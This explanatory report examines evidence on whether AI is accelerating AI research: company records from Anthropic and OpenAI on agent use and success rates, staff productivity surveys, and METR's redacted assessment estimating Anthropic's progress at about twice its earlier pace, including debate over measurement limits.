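No randomized trial seems to have compared machine-learning researchers doing their own work with and without AI yet. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which three teams of four applied AI researchers had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper. They could use Claude, ChatGPT and other tools as they liked. The researchers found AI useful for reviewing literature, refining ideas and carrying out plans they had already specified. They had more trouble reading, checking and combining its output before the deadline. Every team used AI, so the pilot didn't measure how much it helped.

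The small reproduction trial by Nadgir and colleagues did include sessions without AI, and it found a twofold difference in time, a much larger gain than in either METR trial. However, its participants were reproducing published results, whereas the teams in the sprint had to decide for themselves what would count as a result.

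## What do the companies' records of their own AI use show?

AI companies have records of their own researchers' everyday use of agents, though not a randomized trial. Since June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures from these records, and Google has published a few. Unlike any benchmark, the figures cover real research at the companies that build the leading models. But each company decides what to count, often uses its own models to count it, and benefits if its AI looks capable. Outsiders have checked very little of this data.

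### Who writes the code

Before Anthropic launched a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that engineers merged into the company's shared codebase. By May 2026, Anthropic put Claude's share above 80%. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably a little low, because the system that attributes lines to Claude misses some, and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines.

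The share is a poor guide to how much code people produce. If an engineer writes a fixed number of lines and Claude writes the rest, then:

total lines = engineer's lines / (1 − Claude's share)

An engineer who writes 100 lines a day by hand produces 500 in total when Claude's share is 80%, 1,000 when it is 90% and 2,000 when it is 95%. A chart of Claude's share would look nearly flat from 80% to 95%, even though the total amount of code had quadrupled.

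Lines merged per engineer per day have no such ceiling. At Anthropic, they stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Someone who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would have merged 800 in that quarter. Claude would have written at least 640 of them, mostly in addition to the engineer's own code rather than in place of it. The other 160 include lines from automatic tools and lines that the attribution system missed, so engineers may be typing no more than they used to.

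These are two changes in slope rather than a jump. Anthropic dates the first to when Claude began running code instead of only suggesting it for an engineer to copy and paste, and that was partly a change in the software around the model. Anthropic links the second to models that could work on their own for longer. Neither change necessarily coincided with a sudden gain in ability, since engineers also needed time to adopt the tools and learn which tasks to hand over.

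Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. The company also says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write. The GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues supports this caution, because it found that AI tools increased the number of lines far more than the number of releases. In October 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, since AI makes it easy to generate code of very low value.

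Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned someone to it for that long, so counting the fixes as four years saved would overstate the benefit.

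People at Anthropic can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, which was also true at the company that He and colleagues studied. A Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before engineers merge it. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised. Many of the company's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by spring 2026, but some disagree.

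### More agents, running for longer

OpenAI has published more about how much its researchers use agents. It counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The table shows the agents' work per researcher per day, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The August and October figures are OpenAI's own, and the September ones come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

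| | Mid-August 2026 | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

Use by the median researcher roughly quadrupled in about two months, having started from very little. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work Hours Everyday Than Human Researchers*, agent output for the typical research employee had already grown 124-fold between December and the September report. Growth from near zero produces large multiples, and usage measured at list prices also rises when people switch to a more expensive model, so these figures are better evidence of adoption than of ability.

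OpenAI also counts running time in agent-workdays of eight hours. Until June 2026, its agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. In October, they ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. That is about 40 agent-workdays a week, or eight for each day of a five-day working week. An agent stuck on an error for eight hours adds as much to this count as one that finishes a project in that time. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports a similar measure from Anthropic, whose most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August.

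Two of OpenAI's other observations are stronger evidence because they don't depend on how long an agent ran or on a model's verdict. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal help channel also declined, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel staffed by people. Researchers apparently now ask agents questions that they used to ask colleagues.

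The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, in data that go back to January 2025. OpenAI says its computing capacity also grew a great deal over that period, so it can't attribute the whole increase to agents.

### How often agents succeed

Anthropic has also measured how often Claude Code sessions succeed. A Claude model reads the record of each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Anthropic sorts the tasks into four groups, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Anthropic reports that success on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

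One of these sessions dealt with a routine upgrade that had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time on the running jobs until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days.

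The rise from 26% to 76% equals 2.2 units on the logistic curve's ability scale and was faster than the MLE-bench record's rise even in late 2025. But all agents on MLE-bench attempt the same contests, whereas engineers choose what to give Claude. The success rate would rise without any improvement in the model if engineers learned which requests fail and stopped making them, and it would fall if they became more ambitious. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can cause short-term swings. The Claude judge may also miss a mistake that the user missed and count the session as a success.

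OpenAI published its main figures on success in November 2026. A model-based classifier estimates how long each task would take a person and whether the agent completed it. OpenAI gives these success rates for agents working on their own:

| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain on the ability scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.0 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.3 |

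Success on the longer tasks nearly tripled while success on the shorter ones doubled, but much of that difference comes from the longer tasks' lower starting point. The two gains are similar on the ability scale.

OpenAI's September report had used a looser standard, counting tasks as successful even if a person intervened. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one intervention. OpenAI's success rates and Anthropic's 76% can't be used to rank the companies, because Anthropic groups sessions by how open-ended they are and OpenAI groups tasks by length.

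The results also vary widely with the kind of work. The first, third and last rows below are from OpenAI's summary. The others are from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same figures.

| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
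| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference code runs a trained model when people use it. The 25% is surprising because a program can check whether such code is correct and fast, and in Anthropic's test Claude sped up a small training program far more than an expert would in a day. The size of the job may explain the difference. Anthropic's test involves one self-contained program, while OpenAI's inference code has to fit into a large system that many people have built over years. METR's first developer trial found that AI helped least in projects like that. TechRadar gives rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

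Because these success rates differ so much, the overall trend depends on which tasks researchers delegate, as OpenAI acknowledges. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were inference code, the average success rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to 70% of the tasks, the average would rise to 63% even if the agents got no better at either job. Something like this may have happened, because the September report lists technical help and monitoring, which have the two highest success rates in the table, among the uses that had grown notably since January.

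Still, a change in the mix of tasks is unlikely to explain the whole rise. For the average to rise by 23 points in this example, 43% of all tasks would have to switch from inference code to monitoring. OpenAI also found that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before, which should have lowered success rates.

### Is progress on real tasks flat?

OpenAI said its September chart, which covered January to July, showed that success had generally increased across several lengths of task. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, read the same chart as showing flat success on real research tasks at a time when benchmark scores were rising fast.

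Success on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, which is evidence against a flat trend. OpenAI had revised its method by the November report, so the new series doesn't simply continue the old one, but the March and October figures both come from that report.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published after the November report, Naam argues more narrowly that the length of the tasks that agents complete 80% of the time has grown slowly. He puts that length at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

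Both the doubling and the slow growth can be correct. METR's logistic curve can be drawn through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, with the tasks placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric middles of the two ranges. The curve then gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

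The calculation is rough because each curve is fitted to only two points and the 80% horizons are much shorter than the tasks used in the fit, but the October value agrees with Naam's estimate. On these numbers, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the recent pace on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon barely moved, so reliability lagged behind occasional success.

Some short tasks may fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's skill. Researchers sometimes give ambiguous or impossible instructions, and tools can break. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If one in five is impossible, no agent can exceed 80%. Naam raised his estimate for OpenAI to allow for such cases and found that uncertainty about them didn't change his overall conclusions much.

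His comparison with METR shows a wider gap than METR's own measurements do. He puts the horizon on METR's scale at 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's, but he estimated the METR-style horizons from newer models' scores on a capability index, with the horizon doubling about every five points. The longest 80% horizon he reports from METR's chart is 4 hours, for Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes and 27 times Google's 9 minutes. METR's contractors took up to 18 times as long as the maintainers, so familiarity with the code could explain the 15-fold gap with OpenAI, but not the 27-fold gap with Google or either of his estimated gaps.

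The chart Google DeepMind published with Gemini 4 Argon covers a single period, so it can't show a trend. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published success rates in this much detail.

### How much of the work does AI lead?

An agent can write most of a company's code while people make all the important decisions. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much AI contributes to the work as a whole. The company calls this prototype the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale of automation levels:

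| Level | AI's part in the work | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0–AL2 | From none (AL0) to less than full collaboration | under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | about 64–74% |
| AL4, "leads" | Does most of a task from a high-level instruction, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | Finds the problem and develops, tests and deploys a solution with no human involved | none |

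Mint gives the 26% and reports that AL3 and above made up more than 90% of the work. The AL3 range follows from those two figures.

At the shop whose photo model takes nine hours to train, the engineer working at AL3 might decide to rewrite the loading code and have an agent do it while she checks each step. At AL4, she would ask the agent to cut training to three hours, then check on it while it found and fixed the cause. At AL5, the agent would notice that training was slow, decide that this was worth fixing, and put the new program into use by itself.

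To produce the index, Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal documents that record what its staff and agents had worked on. Claude then rated how much of each piece of work AI had done. The share of work rated AL4 rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

Part of the steepness comes from sorting work into levels. Suppose AI's share of the work on each of ten projects grows from 45% to 55%, and a rater counts AI as leading a project once it does more than half the work. AI's share has grown by ten percentage points, but the number of projects it leads has gone from none to all ten. In the same way, a gradual improvement across Anthropic could produce a rapid rise at AL4 as work near the top of AL3 moved into AL4.

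The February and August figures alone don't show whether the growth was sudden. If the share rose steadily on the logistic scale from 1% to 26%, it would have been about 6% in May. About 20 of the 25 percentage points would then have come in the last three months, even without a sudden jump.

The index may miss some of what people contribute, because work discussed in writing is easier to find than decisions someone makes alone or in conversation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges two problems, the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI rate AI's work. If newer Claude models give more generous ratings, or if agents describe their own contributions at length in the documents, the measured share could rise without AI doing more of the work.

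Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organizations access to internal data so they can monitor measures such as this one. METR has already examined some of the company's data for its own assessment. But Naam objects that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, so readers still have to take much of it on trust.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal, set the previous autumn, of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't require a particular success rate or rule out frequent help. In October, OpenAI's agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own, and presumably fewer of the tasks that take days. That is compatible with the definition,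 but it makes the September announcement unsuitable for dating a jump in ability. OpenAI's records also show that agents were still used very little for high-level planning.

### What researchers think agents are worth

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from across its research teams to estimate how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, to leave out the extra work that AI makes possible. The median estimate was about 4 times as much.

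Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about what the question included, and the company cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR surveyed technical workers that same spring and found a median of 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Anthropic's researchers had a model that most of those workers couldn't use, which may explain some of the difference.

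Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* questions how the fourfold estimate fits with another of Anthropic's. The company estimated that the increase would have to be roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold, to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research guesses that a fivefold increase in everyone's working speed would be enough, and reads a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying about eightfold. If fivefold is right, a real fourfold increase in March would have brought Anthropic most of the way to doubling its progress. The poll's answers are probably too high, or else they describe something narrower than working speed, such as how much code and analysis a person produces.

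OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the most advanced coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

The headcount answer implies that agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7, since six people with agents are worth as much as ten without them. The true figure is lower if losing 40% of a team's people would cut its output by less than 40%, which is likely when the team can drop its least important projects. Staff may also have imagined falling back on older agents instead of having none. Even so, 1.7 is much closer to the result of METR's survey than to Anthropic's fourfold estimate. People seem to give lower estimates when the question asks what they would give up to keep agents, though OpenAI's question was only hypothetical.

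Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes a smaller poll in which OpenAI asked 28 researchers whether they would rather have help from the company's latest internal model or from a mid-career engineer together with a model from 2024. All but one chose the latest model.

### Who has the ideas

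OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, those who worked on pretraining (the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text) credited people with every idea they considered central, and models only with helping to carry those ideas out.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, the pretraining researchers said they had worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers responsible for post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named for both models, according to Infobae.

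These are recollections from a small number of people, and it is hard to tell who first had an idea that developed over a long conversation. They also concern two models released about two and a half months apart. If AI began to contribute ideas in that time, it contributed a few suggestions in one area of research.

OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than agents at choosing which ideas to pursue. They complain that agents lack "research taste" and produce work that people have to check closely before running it at full scale. One of them had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

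OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* assesses how much AI has contributed to the company's pretraining. OpenAI's models improved at predicting text much faster in 2026 than before. The company attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a smaller extent to automation, but says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

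## Has AI changed the pace of AI development itself?

The companies' records show how much work agents do, but an agent can write thousands of lines of code without helping to produce a better model. Another test of agents' competence is whether models now improve faster. People and computing power drove progress long before agents could do research. If agents now do useful research, models should improve faster than growth in those two inputs would explain.

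Only work that ends up in a better model can affect the result of this test, so useless code and unread papers don't count. But other things can also speed up progress, such as a human discovery, rapid hiring or a new data centre, and a researcher has to rule these out before crediting AI.

METR applied this test to Anthropic in autumn 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the increase came from AI.

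### One score from many benchmarks

Single benchmarks saturate too quickly to show the pace of progress over several years. A capability index solves this by linking many benchmarks. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, uses the logistic method of Ho and colleagues. The method jointly estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope by finding the values that best fit the known scores.

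Suppose models A and B take an easy benchmark and score 50% and 88%. Models B and C take a harder one and score 27% and 73%. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, B is two units above A, and C is two units above B. C is therefore four units above A, although they never took the same test. This result depends on B, the only model that took both benchmarks. If B had seen the answers to the easy benchmark, its lead over A would be too large, and so would C's.

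AECI is Anthropic's version of the index. Anthropic calculates it from internal data, so it can include unreleased models and unpublished scores. This makes AECI a more up-to-date measure of Anthropic's progress than ECI, but outsiders can't recalculate it.

Acceleration is then the ratio of two growth rates:

acceleration = points gained per year recently / points gained per year earlier

If a model developer's index rose by 10 points a year until October 2025 and by 19 points in the following year, the acceleration is 1.9. This ratio depends on the choice of earlier period but not on the units of the scale.

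Epoch AI research from April 2026 shows how much the earlier period can matter. It found strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures, including ECI and METR's time horizon. Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models made a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other curves fitted individual measures about as well, so Epoch AI couldn't give a precise growth rate.

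A new training method can therefore raise the pace even if AI systems do none of the research. The recent acceleration will look larger if the baseline includes models from before reasoning models than if it includes only reasoning models.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on work at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

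thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the material the team saw. Besides benchmark scores, the material included the computing power Anthropic used for training, the efficiency of its algorithms, staff numbers, spending on agents, surveys, and documents about research that AI had done autonomously. Anthropic also provided records that attributed progress to particular staff members. It withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics for the same reason.

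METR also had scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR didn't have unrestricted access to the models, so it relied heavily on tests that Anthropic had run.

METR estimated that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani quote a similar METR finding that Anthropic's benchmark progress over the past year matched its progress over the previous two years.

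Based on all the evidence it had seen, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the team held this view, but some disagreed.

The result went against METR's expectations. In the assessment, which uncutnews.ch published in German translation as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR explained that a large acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on computing power. Without faster growth in computing power, a company would need a remarkable increase in something else to speed up.

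### How firm is the factor of two?

Much of the uncertainty comes from how the benchmark scores are analysed. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. At 2.9, Anthropic would make as much progress in one year as it used to make in almost three. The gain at 1.1 would be only about five weeks a year, too small to notice without careful measurement.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier results may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster. In the example with 19 points of recent growth, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 if the earlier rate was 13.5 points a year instead of 10. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case a benchmark comparison could undervalue its recent models.

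The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, so progress in research judgement could be much slower. But METR notes that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world, so the index doesn't necessarily overstate progress.

A more serious problem is that readers can't check most of the argument. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the roughly 100-page assessment before publication, and METR says the company redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and say how much they depended on the missing evidence. The redacted evidence might not settle the matter even if it were public, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

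Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that an explanation of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI was speeding up research, but thought it was hard to say by how much. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

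Publishing METR's conclusions without the evidence is better than publishing nothing, since METR had data that outsiders lack and no obvious reason to exaggerate. But the conclusions alone give readers little help in choosing between 1.4 and 1.9, because readers can't examine the individual scores, remove a doubtful model or test a different starting date.

### Computing power and the part played by AI

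Computing power could also explain an acceleration, but only if it started growing faster than before. AI companies use much more of it every year, which improves their models, but steady growth had already contributed to the earlier rate of progress.

If a company's training computation kept growing fourfold every year, the company would use far more of it in 2026 than in 2024, but this growth alone would only sustain the old pace of progress. If the yearly growth had risen to sixteenfold, computing power could explain a doubling of that pace, because one year would bring as much growth as two years had before. METR had Anthropic's figures for training computation in many areas and was confident that faster growth in it had not caused the acceleration.

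The remaining possible causes are AI, human discoveries, new sources of data and better use of existing machines. METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. On this simple reading, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution.

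METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025, and Anthropic credited people with the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview. AI's share appears to have grown since, and METR's account is that AI is now the main reason the faster pace has continued. A chart with one bend in October 2025 would look the same whether AI had caused the whole change or only its later part.

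The published evidence for the 80% figure is thin. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. METR says the interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

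Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a more specific objection. Besides training its main models, a company uses computing power to run experiments, and ruling out faster growth in the first doesn't rule out faster growth in the second. If AI lets researchers come up with ideas and code more quickly, Anthropic has a strong reason to buy more computing power to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which labour includes work by both people and AI:

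software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45

By this formula, tripling software progress through labour alone would take about 7.4 times as much labour. If research computing power grew in proportion to labour, tripling both would be enough. Labour would then account for 55% of the gain and computing power for 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% leaves about 44% for AI, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

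Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives rather than its records, so the true share could be higher. AI could also reasonably get credit for some of the effect of the extra machines, because the machines would have been less useful without AI to write experiments for them. But the lower figure is safer for judging AI's competence. By that figure, AI still contributes substantially to building better models, though less than the 80% figure would imply.

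### From twelve times faster to twice as fast

Anthropic's staff give much higher estimates. In informal polls on Slack in October 2026, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

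Even if the answers were accurate, they could be compatible with a company that progresses only about twice as fast. When AI speeds up only part of a job, the overall gain is:

overall speed = 1 / (share not sped up + share sped up / speedup)

For example, if AI makes 52% of the work in a 100-day project 12 times as fast and doesn't affect the rest, those 52 days shrink to about 4, but the other 48 remain. The project then takes just over 52 days, so it goes 1.9 times as fast. The 52% is chosen to produce this result, and nobody has measured the real share.

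In this example, speeding up the same tasks further would hardly help. Doing them 12 times as fast instead of 6 would save only about four more days, and even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 48 days. For a much larger speedup, AI would have to take on more of the work. If it made 80% of the work 12 times as fast, the whole project would go 3.75 times as fast.

Cotra reaches a similar result by a different route. She treats AI capability as the product of training computation and what Anthropic calls compute multipliers, the improvements in algorithms that get more out of the same machines. Since the two are multiplied, their percentage growth rates (measured on a logarithmic scale) add up. If each had contributed half of the old growth, doubling the total with no change in computing power would require algorithms to improve three times as fast:

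0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2

If algorithms had contributed two-thirds of the old growth, 2.5 times would be enough. Cotra gives the same range, 2.5 to 3 times, then widens it to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to make algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find, and faster research uses up the easy ones sooner, so Cotra's final guess is that researchers would have to work about 10 times as fast.

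Cotra notes that this figure is close to the 12 times in the staff polls. She compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, so the two figures describe the same thing only if AI speeds up nearly everything researchers do. If AI made only 52% of their work 12 times as fast, their labour would be 1.9 times as productive. Under her assumptions of equal shares, algorithms would then improve about 1.4 times as fast and AI capability as a whole only 1.2 times as fast.

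So the twelvefold estimate alone can't support a doubling of the overall pace. Much depends on how much of a researcher's job it covers, which the polls don't establish. The result also depends on the assumed shares, and the earlier guesses by Redwood Research and Anthropic at the speedup needed ranged from fivefold to fortyfold.

Kwa (2026), also of METR, tried to estimate the effect on researchers from the eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic reported for the spring of 2026. Under several standard economic models, he found that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This increase is much smaller than eightfold because coding is only part of the job.

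Kwa's calculation assumes that an average line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, which Anthropic's warning about line counts makes doubtful. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him. If researchers were only a little over twice as productive in the spring, Cotra's model would imply a much smaller effect on the pace of progress than a doubling. METR's estimate refers to October, when Anthropic had newer models, so both estimates could be right.

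### What Anthropic told the public

Before METR's assessment came out, Anthropic published estimates of its own acceleration in an August risk report and in the system cards for two models, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. thezvi gives the figure from the Opus card, and Infobae gives the one from the Haiku card.

| Document | Pace compared with earlier progress |
|---|---|
| Risk report, public version, August 2026 | significantly faster, but less than 2 times |
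| Risk report, private version, August 2026 | just under 2 times |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | at least 1.5 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR's assessment, November 2026 | 1.9 times |

The last three rows don't establish that the acceleration itself was increasing. The Opus figure is a minimum, not a best estimate. METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card because METR included data from newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. All three figures also fall within METR's confidence interval.

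The unreleased models extend the faster growth beyond Mythos Preview, which makes it harder to argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could argue that.

The difference between the two versions of the August report is more troubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research, while the private version gave a central estimate of a speedup just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

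A company could honestly describe 1.97 as "less than 2", but "about 2" would tell readers more, as METR suggested. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Anthropic made its AI's contribution look smaller in public than in private, though a company about to sell shares might be expected to do the opposite.

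METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR (2026) had been more critical of the previous risk report, from February. In a May review, it found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticized for its small sample, wording and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic's argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work. By November, METR thought this was probably happening.

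The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic uses it in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on dangerous capabilities. According to Cotra, the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI rather than from computing power or other inputs. Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it might meet the threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has.

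Her reading is reasonable but depends on which earlier rate is used for comparison. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, while METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR also lists reasons to think that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. If the company had sustained a rate 20% above METR's baseline before AI contributed much, an acceleration of 1.9 would become about 1.6. But the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects, so the company could reach the threshold before its measured pace has doubled.

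### Will the acceleration continue?

In July 2026, Whitfill and Cunningham introduced a paper in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published by METR. The paper models how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to keep the acceleration going by itself.

Each new model makes researchers faster, but the next improvement is harder to find, so the pace of progress depends on which effect is larger. Suppose each generation of models speeds up research by a factor of 1.5, and the next one takes 1.3 times as much work. If one generation takes 12 months, the following ones take about 10.4, 9 and 7.8 months, so progress keeps accelerating. If each generation takes 1.7 times as much work instead, the intervals grow to 13.6 and then 15.4 months, even though each model still speeds up research.

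This is also why a lasting change of slope requires more than one improvement in AI. Cotra points out that growth in the number of human researchers and in computing power used to offset the increasing difficulty, and that the number of researchers is still growing at roughly the same rate. If the pace doubles, the difficulty grows faster too, so AI's contribution has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. An AI system that made researchers ten times as fast and then never improved would produce a burst of progress that gradually faded.

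Cotra warns that what she calls a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. The extrapolation assumes that the feedback continues to outweigh the growing difficulty and that researchers don't run short of other resources, such as computing power or data.

METR found no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or possible algorithmic improvements would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion, according to thezvi.

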